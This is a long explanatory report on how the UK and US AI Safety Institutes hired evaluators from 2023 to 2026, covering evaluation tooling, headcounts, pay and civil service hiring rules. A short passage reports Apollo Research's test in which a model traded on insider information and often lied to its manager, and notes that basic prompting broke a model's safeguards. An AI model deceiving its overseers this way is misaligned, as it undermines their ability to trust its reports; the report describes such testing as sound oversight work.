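# Hiring by the UK and US AI Safety Institutes and its effect on AI safety training, 2023–2025

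## The institutes, the work they hire for, and the claim about training

The UK and US AI Safety Institutes, which both date from 2023, are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. To do this testing, they needed machine-learning researchers and engineers, whom AI companies were also competing to hire. Many people in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, believe that this recruitment also changed how newcomers train. In their view, the people running courses and fellowships saw that governments wanted staff who could test models, and began training them. This is plausible, but it depends on several claims, any of which could be wrong.

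### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The institutes mostly run evaluations on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of the work is programming. In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, the free software framework it uses. *Inspect*, the AI Security Institute's introductory guide, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table of questions with their correct answers, or targets. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model, which can be as simple as sending it the question. The scorer grades the answer.

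The AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* for the same software has a harmless example with one question, "What is the capital of Australia?", and the target answer "Canberra". The solver sends the model a prompt with instructions to reply with only the answer, or with a code word if it needs help. If the model replies with the code word, the solver adds a hint to the conversation (the city is not Sydney or Melbourne and starts with C) and calls the model again. The scorer then compares the final reply with the target. Even in this example, somebody's judgement affects the result, because a model that needed the hint gets the same mark as one that did not.

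A single question reveals very little about a model, so tests use many, and the main result is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Accuracy is usually reported with a standard error, which measures how far it could vary by chance. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported in its account of its approach to evaluations that, in an early test, it had put 101 microbiology questions to a set of models from 2021 to 2023, and that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. If the questions are independent, the standard error of a share p on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n). For 60% on 101 questions, that is about 5 percentage points, so chance cannot account for a rise of about 55 points.

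Harder tests take more work to build. For questions with many acceptable wordings, such as how to store passwords securely, the tutorial uses a second call to a model as the grader. By default the model under test grades itself, though a careful evaluator will probably want to choose a different model. In another example, the model works in a sealed-off Linux machine with a command line and Python, and has three attempts and at most 30 messages to find a hidden string. Someone has to build that machine, set those limits, and read the transcripts to find out whether a failure came from the model or from a broken set-up.

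Some of the work is not coding. *Our First Year*, an account of the UK institute's first twelve months by Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer, describes two methods that depend on people. In red-teaming, experts in a threat such as cyber-attack work directly with a model through realistic scenarios. In a human uplift study, which resembles a randomised medical trial, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task, and researchers measure whether access to AI makes them better at it.

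Apollo Research, an outside partner of the UK institute, tested a model's behaviour by having it act as a stock trader at a fictional company. Apollo told the model that insider trading was illegal, put it under pressure over the company's finances and then gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager. This demonstration covered only one scenario, so it doesn't show how often models do such things in real use. To test safeguards, the institute worked with the company Faculty AI and found that basic prompting broke a model's protections immediately.

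The UK institute evaluates models but does not certify them or label them "safe", and it takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release them.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the UK institute from its beginnings, argued in September 2023 that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". He made the argument in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the institute was then called.

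Two months later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave more detailed reasons in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It said that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most of this work took place inside the leading AI companies, where outsiders could not verify the results. The companies' own safety research followed no common standard. The department thought only governments could provide the very sensitive knowledge needed for tests that bear on national security. It also argued that governments could not make good policy on a technology they understood so poorly, which is the most direct reason for hiring. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had one frontier AI researcher among roughly 1,500 civil servants.

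The argument that AI companies should not mark their own homework has a weakness. The UK institute is not a regulator, and it relies on companies' cooperation for early access to their models. It adds an evaluator with no product to sell, but outsiders can check little of its work either, because it publishes only a selection of results and keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests.

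Some independent testing of AI systems existed before the UK government began recruiting. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic before mid-2023 to test unreleased systems for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Teams inside the companies did similar work. Heidy Khlaaf, for instance, led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex before taking charge of the security firm Trail of Bits' work with the Taskforce. A few academics had also started on evaluations. The government therefore joined a small market that already had buyers, which makes it harder to argue that the institutes alone created the demand for evaluators.

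### The two institutes and their names

The UK institute has had four names. The government announced it in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, to help Britain build and adopt safe AI (*Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*). Its emphasis had moved towards safety research by 18 June, when the government named Ian Hogarth as chair (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). It became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. On 14 February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute to signal a focus on risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons.

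The UK institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology throughout its hiring of 2023 to 2025. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up that department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the institute among the functions that moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet.

The Biden administration set up the US institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser to President Biden, became its head in February 2024, and the institute hired researchers after that. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards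 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its name since October 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center's tasks still include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

It is still formally part of the Commerce Department, but its ties to the White House have become closer. In October, Reuters relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials there (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November, ABC News cited two former government officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). For simplicity, "the UK institute" and "the US institute" refer to the two bodies under all their names.

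### Training programmes and talent pull

A training programme is a course, bootcamp, fellowship or mentorship scheme that prepares people for AI safety work. A bootcamp, such as ARENA in London, teaches technical skills intensively over a few weeks, largely through coding exercises. A mentored research fellowship, such as MATS in Berkeley, pairs participants with established researchers who supervise a project. In a reading course, such as one run by BlueDot Impact, a group reads set texts and discusses them regularly, usually online.

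Talent pull is the effect of an employer's vacancies on what people choose to learn and what programmes choose to teach. It requires a demand signal, meaning anything outsiders can use to work out which skills the employer wants. Job adverts are the obvious example, but pay bands, published tools and cash prizes can also be demand signals.

The UK institute sent such signals from the start. When Hogarth became chair in June 2023, he publicly asked AI specialists and safety researchers to get in touch, and mentioned the £100 million. A contributor unconnected to the Taskforce soon copied the appeal to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site read by many people interested in AI safety, under the title *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*. So the news reached potential applicants, and probably the people who train them, at almost no cost to the government.

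Inspect was a different kind of signal. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, Hogarth hoped Inspect would become a "building block" for other institutes, research organisations and academia. A teacher who builds a course on Inspect is training students on a possible employer's software, but may have chosen it only because it is free and works well.

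Two other things can look like talent pull to an outside observer. First, a programme may train people whom no employer has asked for, as it would if its founders taught evaluations in 2022 on a hunch that evaluators would be needed. Second, a foundation's grants for teaching evaluations can add a module to a syllabus even if no employer is recruiting. In principle, one can separate these effects from talent pull by imagining that the vacancies did not exist but the founders' convictions and the grants did. Any change in teaching that would still have happened is not talent pull.

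The effect of the UK institute's hiring is hard to isolate because the institute was also a funder. According to Ilott and Leung, by November 2024 it was paying for outside research on systemic risks from AI and had launched a bounty for new evaluations. Their article ended with a reminder that the institute was hiring. Someone who started working on evaluations that winter could have been responding to the research funding, the bounty or the job openings.

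### The claim as five premises

Laid out in full, the claim that government hiring reshaped AI safety training has five parts:

1. The institutes hired enough technical staff to matter in a field of this size. Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build, run or interpret evaluations, as distinct from policy and operations staff.
2. The institutes specified the skills they wanted closely enough for a teacher to act on.
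3. Training programmes changed what they taught, or whom they admitted, in the direction of evaluation work.
4. Graduates of those programmes took jobs at the institutes.
5. The hiring caused the change in the programmes.

The first premise depends as much on the size of the field as on the number of hires. In October 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the UK institute's team as one of the largest in the world for safety evaluation. That is the institute's own description, and the field has so few evaluators that a team could fit that description without being very big. For the same reason, a number of posts that would be trivial in software engineering could be a large share of the openings in this field.

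On the second, the early signals were vague. A call for "an AI specialist or safety researcher" gave too little detail to design a syllabus around. The Frontier AI Taskforce was slightly more specific in September 2023, when it asked for researchers interested in "technical risk assessments of frontier models". Inspect gave a much clearer signal, because anyone could download it and see what writing an evaluation involved.

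Testing the third premise requires comparing what a programme taught before and after the hiring began. A programme that has always taught evaluations has not changed, even if it suits the institutes well, and one that added them before June 2023 cannot have been responding to this hiring.

For the fourth, the measure is placements, the jobs that graduates take at a named employer after a programme. A placement shows that a graduate was good enough to hire, but not that the programme was the reason they were hired, because some fellows are already accomplished researchers when they arrive and might have got the same job without it.

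The fifth premise is the hardest to establish, and the other four could all be true without it. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary in 2023, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to the institute's founding paper. The release could have led governments to hire evaluators and, separately, led companies, funders and teachers to take up evaluations. Hiring and training would then have increased together without either causing the other.

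The fifth can also be true when the fourth is false. A programme might redesign its course in the hope of government jobs that its graduates never got, so the vacancies would have changed the teaching but done little for anyone's career. Placement counts therefore cannot show whether the vacancies changed the teaching. Better evidence would be programme staff explaining at the time why they changed a course, or a change that soon followed a particular advert or tool and did not appear in programmes aimed at other employers.

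## How many researchers the UK institute hired, and from where

The UK institute grew from one AI researcher in June 2023 to more than 100 technical staff by March 2026. That is quick for a government body, but most of the growth came after May 2024, when the team had only just passed 30. The first premise, that the institutes hired enough technical staff to matter, is harder to judge because for its first eight months the UK institute mostly published its researchers' combined years of experience rather than their number.

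### The headcount

The only researcher in June 2023 was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in frontier AI and had paused a PhD that April to join the science department. In September 2023, after 11 weeks of hiring, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that its research team had over 50 years of combined experience. On 30 October it put the total at 150 years. Hogarth called this a tripling of the team's "capacity", but that does not establish how many people were on the team.

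The department counted 14 researchers in the Taskforce in a written parliamentary answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament. The answer is undated, but it uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, which the institute had only from 7 September 2023 until the Bletchley summit at the start of November, so the count is probably from those eight weeks.

In February 2024, Hogarth reported in the institute's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), that it had taken on 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had over 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024).

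It is unclear whether the institute met that target. Ilott and Leung gave no headcount in their anniversary article of November 2024. A year later, in *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's new director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that the team had grown but did not say by how much. DSIT, the science department, gave the next firm number, over 100 technical staff, in its annual report for the year to March 2026.

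If the institute grew steadily from 30 people in May 2024 to 100 in March 2026, it had about 53 at the end of 2024, which is within the target range. At its February to May 2024 pace of roughly two extra people a month, it would have had about 45. Both the 30 and the 100 are minimum figures, and "technical staff" may include engineers whom Hogarth left out when he counted "technical researchers". The target was within reach, but the published figures aren't enough to establish whether the institute met it.

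The published totals for 2026 conflict. In May, the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had "roughly 100 employees". A month later, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, an advert for a new head, put the total at approximately 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. The newspaper's figure probably covers only technical staff, since it is so close to the institute's count of them. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* also seems to have counted only technical staff in May 2024, when it reported "just over 30 London staff".

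In its advert for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, which closed in April 2026, the AI Safety Institute put its workforce at around 250. Nobody has explained the difference of 50 between the two adverts' figures, but it matters little here because the relevant figure is the technical count, which the institute still gave as "100+" in November 2026.

| Date | Staff | Combined experience | Source |
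|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 researcher | 3 years | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| September 2023 | no figure | over 50 years | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| September or October 2023 (probable date) | 14 researchers | no figure | Parallel Parliament |
| 30 October 2023 | no figure | 150 years | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers | 168 years (January) | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | over 30 technical researchers | no figure | AI Security Institute |
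| March 2026 | over 100 technical staff | no figure | DSIT |
| June 2026 | over 100 technical staff, about 200 in all | no figure | AI Security Institute |

These figures count people in post, not people hired. If a team grows by 70 while 15 people leave, it has hired 85, and applicants could have filled any of those 85 vacancies. The institute must therefore have hired more people from 2023 to 2025 than the growth in the table.

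### Counting years instead of people

Hogarth promised in 2023 to hold the Taskforce accountable by tracking its researchers' total years of experience, and in February 2024 he was still calling this the institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator. The measure has some merit, because a department could hire 20 recent graduates in a summer and still have nobody able to argue with OpenAI about a test result, and a headcount would not reveal the problem. But total years of experience is also a flawed measure, as dividing it by the number of people shows.

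Dividing the late October total of 150 years of experience by the department's count of 14 researchers gives an average of about 10.7 years. The early 2024 average was 168 ÷ 23, or about 7.3 years, if both figures cover the same people. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the team gained nine researchers over the winter but only 18 years of experience, or two years per additional person. The new recruits may have been very junior, or some experienced people may have left. The 150 years may also have included advisers and part-timers whom the department did not count among its 14 researchers, or the count of 14 may have been several weeks older than the total of 150. Hogarth published no breakdown that would show which explanation is right.

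He did not define "frontier AI experience" either. An average of 7.3 years in January 2024 means that a typical researcher started around the autumn of 2016, before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented in 2017. Much of the total must therefore be experience in machine learning generally. By December 2023, in the House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the government's spokesman was describing the rise from three to 150 as years of "PhD-level experience in AI safety". That is a different claim, because many people have worked in machine learning for a decade without ever working on safety.

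A single senior appointment can substantially raise the team's total years of experience. If a professor with 20 years in the field joined the team of 23 for one day a week, the total would rise by 12%, from 168 to 188, but the team's available working time would rise by less than 1%. Such an appointment is plausible, because Yarin Gal, the institute's first research director, kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford. How the institute counted his years of experience is not public. Hiring ten graduates with a year's experience each would enlarge the team by 43% but raise the total by only 6%.

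The total would also rise without any hiring if the institute kept its tally up to date, because a team of 23 gains 23 years of experience every year. Between 4 and 6 of the 18 years added over that winter could have come from the experience existing staff gained in those three months.

The measure is nearly useless for judging the effect on training. Courses and fellowships mostly prepare people for their first job in the field, and hires at that level add little to total years of experience. The institute could have doubled its hiring of newcomers, or stopped it, without much changing the total Hogarth reported. The fourth progress report, in May 2024, dropped the measure and gave only a headcount.

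### How the institute found people

Some of the recruitment was public. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce invited researchers to fill in an expression-of-interest form, and it advertised on LinkedIn for senior research engineers and senior software engineers. The vacancies that Hogarth listed the following February were again mostly for experienced people: a head of engineering, a senior research scientist, and leaders for the cyber and safeguards teams. Research engineer and research scientist posts without "senior" in the title appear in the report of May 2024. A newcomer reading the announcements of the first few months would have learned that the government wanted AI researchers, but would have found few named jobs to apply for. (The expression-of-interest form has outlived the start-up phase. Several of the openings on the AI Security Institute job board in October 2026 were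 still of that kind.)

Much of the early hiring happened through personal contact. Hogarth and Rajkumar did the first round themselves in July 2023. On a later trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth found that AI researchers he had not approached were urging people they knew to join. From 2024 the institute could also appoint some specialists without an open competition. The regulator, the Civil Service Commission, describes this arrangement in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). By 2026 the institute had a team whose job included seeking out researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies and startups, and maintaining a presence at conferences and in the AI safety community.

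The organiser of a bootcamp in another city cannot respond to a job filled through these private channels. If much of the hiring in 2023 happened this way, the headcount overstates the demand that outsiders could see.

The senior appointments were partly a way to attract other researchers. While Hogarth was hiring in July 2023, one potential recruit doubted that he would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving", who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving was appointed as a research director in February 2024. Hogarth then named him alongside Gal, Jade Leung (who had led OpenAI's governance work) and Chris Summerfield (a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford), and told any researcher who would love to work with such people to apply. Irving later wrote in his essay *Why I joined AISI* that people often asked about his decision because they were considering a similar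 one, and he invited them to follow. This was a sensible strategy for an employer that could not match company pay, though nobody has published evidence of how many people it brought in.

The external advisory board's first members included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team; and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Their involvement presumably reassured researchers who wondered whether the government was serious, but Hogarth's progress reports do not attribute any particular hire to the board.

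Some people worked for the institute without joining its staff. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, co-founders of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society. The institute also had 11 partner organisations by the end of October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024, including Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, which helped build its evaluations. The headcount therefore understates the institute's demand for evaluators, because outside organisations did some of the work and had to find people for it.

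The institute also planned to recruit through a San Francisco office, which it announced in May 2024. *Announcing our San Francisco office* gave hiring "more top talent" as the first reason for opening it. Computer Weekly reported that the office would open that summer and start with a research director and a technical team. There is little later record of it. Neither Ilott and Leung in November 2024 nor Beaumont in December 2025 mentioned it among the institute's achievements, the job board of October 2026 advertised posts in London, and the institute's current description of itself does not mention an American office. The San Francisco office may have opened briefly or not at all. If it had become a major employer, there would probably be more evidence of it.

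The two progress reports of 2023 named Gal, Leung, David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury as recruits, but Krueger and Chowdhury had left by February 2024. Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, returned to academic work and advocacy after about six months. He had joined to help plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit, so his departure is not very surprising. The reasons for Chowdhury's departure are less clear. When Hogarth announced her recruitment in October 2023, she was also running Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems for social harms. About three months later he wrote that they would find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects.

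The two departures show how loosely "recruited" was used in 2023, when it covered full-time staff, professors who kept their university posts and the head of another organisation. Losing two people from a team of about 20 would be unremarkable at most employers. Of the leaders Hogarth advertised in February 2024, Leung and Summerfield were still on the institute's list of leaders in November 2026, and Irving and Gal were not.

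### The institute's share of the field

There is no official count of AI safety researchers, and unofficial counts depend on whom they include, for instance whether they include academics who study why image classifiers fail. The institute's share of the field can therefore only be estimated for assumed field sizes. If the field had 500 technical researchers, the institute's 30 in May 2024 would be 6% of it, and its 100 in March 2026 would be 20% if the field had not grown. With 2,000 researchers, the shares would be 1.5% and 5%. The field did grow over those two years, so the 2026 percentages are too high for either starting size.

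Evaluation is a narrower specialism, and the institute is a more significant employer in it. In May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical researchers and was already calling its team one of the largest in the world. If that was right, hardly any employer had more than a few dozen people doing this work, so 20 or 30 new posts noticeably increased the number of jobs.

The institute's technical team grew by about 70 people between May 2024 and March 2026, or 35 to 40 a year, not counting replacements for people who left. That is enough to matter to a training programme with a few dozen participants, if a fair share of the posts were open to people early in their careers. The case that hiring mattered to such programmes is much weaker for 2023, when the institute added perhaps 15 to 20 researchers, many through personal contact and some part-time. A programme that turned towards evaluations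 that year was responding to very few jobs, or to an expectation that more would follow.

### Whether the institute took staff from other safety work

Many of the institute's early recruits had already been working on AI safety. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that its researchers had experience at Microsoft, DeepMind and three groups that work on safety, which were the university-based Center for Human-Compatible AI and two non-profits, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. The Taskforce also listed Redwood and the Center for AI Safety among the organisations it was working with, so it was drawing staff from small groups whose help it wanted. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) wrote that the institute had "poached" big names from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

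The objection to this hiring is that it moves safety researchers around without adding any. This objection is strongest when the institute hires from small organisations, because a non-profit with ten people may have to drop a project when one leaves, while a company with hundreds of researchers can cover the loss. In May 2024, MPs on the Commons science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to keep empowering it to recruit, Research Professional News reported.

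Irving has given the best argument that a transfer can be worthwhile in itself. He thought every part of safety was short of staff, but that technical work close to policy had an even greater shortage, especially of senior people. One more researcher would therefore do more good in government than on a company's safety team, though he also said it would be bad if everybody made the same move. All but one of the people he consulted agreed with his choice. However, he chose whom to consult and was explaining his own decision in an essay meant to attract applicants, so neither his argument nor their agreement is neutral evidence. His reasoning is also about researchers at large companies, and it applies less well to a non-profit that has lost one of its few staff.

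The institute's defenders can also point to people it hired from outside AI safety. The New York Times described a workforce drawn from British intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies, and few intelligence officers would otherwise have ended up at an AI safety non-profit. Pawan Mudigonda, now a research director, came from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on AlphaEvolve, which was not a safety project but a system for discovering better algorithms. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the institute's red team, joined after Harvard instead of taking a tech job in San Francisco. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that it accepts almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsors their visas, which allows it to hire people like Davies.

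These individual cases show only that the institute hired some outsiders. It has not published how many of its technical staff were new to AI safety when they arrived. Age and visa status are poor evidence of this, since a 25-year-old may have spent several years on safety research as a student, and a researcher who came to London on a visa may already have worked in the field. The early list of employers suggests that many of the 2023 hires already worked in AI safety. The later growth, to more than 100, is harder to explain that way, because the field is small and has a limited number of experienced evaluators.

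Even when the institute hires someone who already works in AI safety, it can create an opening for a newcomer. If it hires a researcher from Redwood, and Redwood replaces them with someone from a university lab, the lab then has a vacancy, and eventually one of these vacancies goes to someone from outside the field. The field still gains one job, but the newcomer's job is outside government. This happens only if the employers who lose people can afford to replace them and can find someone suitable. Otherwise the researcher has only changed employers, and there is no extra job for anyone to train for.

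## Pay, hiring rules and retention at the UK institute

The UK institute offers its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, though a few leaders can earn more. That is high for the civil service but low for AI research. The institute reaches these figures by adding an allowance to ordinary government salaries, and it has hired many people under exceptions to the rule that government jobs be filled by open competition. These measures helped it grow, but in mid-2026 pay and retention were still among its leaders' top priorities.

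### Base pay and allowance

The institute assigns each technical post a level from 3 to 7. Every salary combines base pay, which appears to follow normal civil service rates, with a technical talent allowance, which makes up roughly half of the total. The table compares the AI Security Institute's 2025 advert *Research Scientist* with its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026.

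| Level | Total pay, both years | Base, 2025 | Allowance, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £35,720 | £29,280–39,280 | £37,150 | £27,850–37,850 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £42,495 | £42,505–52,505 | £44,195 | £40,805–50,805 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £55,805 | £49,195–59,195 | £58,040 | £46,960–56,960 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £68,770 | £56,230–66,230 | £71,525 | £53,475–63,475 |
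| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £71,525 | £73,475 |

A Level 7 researcher in 2025 would have received £145,000, made up of £68,770 in base pay and a £76,230 allowance. The employer also pays into a pension, but only in proportion to base pay. At 28.97%, the rate in the 2026 adverts, its contribution would be about £19,900, bringing the package to about £164,900. If the allowance also counted towards the pension, the contribution would be about £42,000.

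*Research Scientist, AISI*, an AI Security Institute advert from April 2026, lists a pension contribution of £24,624, which is 28.97% of the full £85,000 salary. The institute's other adverts apply the percentage to base pay, which for this job is £42,495 and would give a contribution of about £12,300. The higher figure is probably an error made by an automatic form, but an applicant comparing job offers could have overestimated this one by £12,300 a year.

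The allowance lets the institute pay specialists far more than colleagues of similar rank. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, a mid-2026 advert for a non-technical job, listed a salary of £44,620. A Level 4 researcher's base pay is almost the same, but the researcher would get at least another £40,805. The institute places its technical posts outside the government's pay framework for digital, data and technology staff, saying the posts require in-depth expertise in frontier AI.

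Pay at a given level has hardly changed since the institute began. In November 2023 The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the first adverts offered £85,000 to £135,000. An advert open until August 2024 had the same range for Levels 4 to 6. A later advert that year added Level 3, and Level 7 had appeared by 2025. Level 4 still started at £85,000 in June 2026, as it had in 2024, so inflation has reduced the value of that salary. Base pay rose by 4% between the two adverts in the table, but the institute cut the allowance by the same amount in pounds. At Level 7, the only gain was about £800 a year in pension contributions.

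Level 3 matters most to training programmes because people with little experience would naturally start there, but the institute does not always recruit at that level. The April 2026 advert started at Level 4, and for the June post the institute expected to appoint at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for an exceptional candidate.

### The gap with company pay

The Stack compared the institute's first salaries with the roughly £39,000 earned by the average civil servant in London, and with a 2018 newspaper report that OpenAI was paying researchers over $1 million. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff had walked away from multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. It put the institute's £145,000 pay ceiling at about $195,000, which is about a fifth of even the 2018 OpenAI figure.

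These company figures are for sought-after researchers, and a typical employee probably earned much less. A newcomer with no such offer gives up far less by taking a government salary of £65,000 or £85,000. The pay gap is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to hiring senior people than to hiring people straight from a fellowship.

The institute's pay can be modest even for posts with a lot of responsibility. In early 2026 it offered £105,000, the bottom of Level 5, for someone to lead its work on cyber and autonomous systems, according to Jobsgopublic's *Head Cyber and Autonomous Systems*. The government offered much more for the institute's most senior scientist, evidently because it did not expect a sense of mission to be enough to fill that job. DSIT's *Chief Research Officer*, an advert from June 2026, listed a salary of £230,000 for running the institute jointly with a director on £100,000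 to £162,500. That was £56,000 more than the department had offered a few months earlier for a director general, who ranks above a director, according to Dunton's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*.

### The ordinary hiring rules

In *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, a 2026 interview with GovInsider, Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at the institute, described some of the obstacles to hiring specialists. He gave no figures for how many candidates the institute had lost because of the hiring rules. He now works at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, where he manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship, which trains AI safety researchers.

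By default, the civil service appoints people on merit through fair and open competition. A department advertises a post and judges all applicants against the same criteria. About 93% of new civil service appointments in 2024–25 were made this way, according to the Civil Service Commission. The rule makes it harder for officials to give jobs to their friends. It also helps people leaving training programmes, who can see the vacancy and apply even if they know nobody at the institute.

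The main drawback of open competition is that it is slow. The Civil Service Commission noted that leading AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after applying. Open competition can't move that quickly, but some of the delay comes from the institute's own choices. In both 2024 and 2026, it told candidates to expect up to six stages, including technical tests and several interviews.

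In name-blind recruitment, sifters cannot see candidates' names. This makes it harder to favour an acquaintance or to discriminate by sex or ethnicity. Wallich thinks it can also make niche technical talent harder to identify, likely because AI researchers build their reputations on papers and code, which are hard to look up without a name. For the June 2026 post, the institute required a record of relevant work, such as publications or blog posts.

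In a field as small as AI safety, a recruiter could easily assume a candidate is good because the name is familiar. A bootcamp graduate unknown to the institute's staff may do better when the sifters cannot see names.

Wallich had the same worry about standard panels, which assess all candidates in the same way. Such panels make decisions more consistent and easier to defend if a rejected candidate complains. But a panel with fixed questions and perhaps no specialist may struggle to tell an excellent evaluator from someone who merely interviews well. The rules leave some room for adjustment. For the pay and reward lead, the institute planned to assess general behaviours such as "Seeing the Big Picture", whereas for the research scientist post of April 2026 it chose to assess experience and technical skills.

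Security clearance is a more absolute barrier. All recruits need a criminal record check and the government's baseline security check, and further requirements depend on the post. In June 2026 the institute strongly preferred, but did not require, people eligible for a counter-terrorist check. The 2025 advert, for a team that briefs senior decision-makers on where AI is heading, was stricter. Candidates needed Security Clearance, which requires at least two years of UK residence, and had to be willing to undergo Developed Vetting, a higher level, if the job called for it.

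An American researcher who had just moved from Berkeley could not have met the residence requirement for that job. Wallich pointed out that even when such a person can join the institute, the clearance process can prevent them from sharing what they know in classified settings. The government pays for expertise it can't use in some of the meetings where it would matter most. The case for vetting is still strong, because the institute works with national security agencies on weapons and cyber-attacks, and a leak could do serious harm.

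The terms for applicants from abroad also vary between adverts. The institute is usually open to foreigners, but its April 2026 advert used the department's standard terms, which listed eligible nationalities and offered no visa sponsorship. A foreign graduate who saw only that advert would reasonably have concluded that the institute was closed to them.

Wallich's last complaint was that rigid promotion structures can frustrate staff. Fixed grades and pay bands limit favouritism and control costs, but they give a manager little to offer a researcher who can get a better-paid job elsewhere. A researcher who moves from the top of Level 6 to Level 7 earns an extra £10,000, and can then earn more only by becoming one of the institute's senior leaders.

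### Hiring by exception

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt some appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The institute was using such exceptions by 2024. The advert that closed that August gave the contract type as "Temporary (not fair and open)", with a length of 12 to 24 months. Despite the exception, anyone could read the advert and apply.

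In 2024 the institute also asked the Commission for a faster way to make these appointments. It argued that it had to build a team quickly and that the skills it needed did not exist elsewhere in government. This led to a pilot of "Class Approvals", which let a department get permission to fill a certain type of role before choosing anyone, without returning to the Commission for each person.

The Commission set conditions on the type of role and the selection process, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. At first it allowed only a few appointments. After monitoring how the institute used them, it raised the limit and extended the approach to other organisations. Jade Leung credited the process with letting the institute compete for sought-after specialists. The Commission's account has no figures on the time saved, and both the Commission and the institute had an interest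 in presenting the pilot as a success.

The institute made substantial use of the arrangement. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people at the institute, all on 24-month temporary appointments, with notification dates from April to October 2025. Pay Band 2 is the rank of director, but the list also covers people on equivalent pay, which is presumably why it includes research engineers and software engineers. The other 18 people on the list, at other bodies or in other programmes, were all on secondment.

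Fifteen is a large number for an organisation whose technical team was growing by 35 to 40 people a year. The comparison is rough, because some of the 15 posts were not technical and some of the people may have started before the department notified the Commission. The list also leaves out lower-paid recruits, so it cannot be used to work out how often the institute hired beginners by exception.

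To keep these people beyond the 24-month limit, the institute presumably has to find another legal basis, such as an open competition for a permanent job. It was also using that route by 2025, when it advertised the research scientist post as permanent and open to competition.

### Conflicts of interest

The institute has more reason than most public bodies to worry about conflicts of interest, because it tests unreleased products from companies that its staff might own shares in or later work for. According to the New York Times, Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 the newspaper was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much. Hogarth probably gave up less than that ratio implies, because new share issues would have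 diluted his stake, but he called the choice "expensive". A researcher who joins from an AI company and owns shares in it poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

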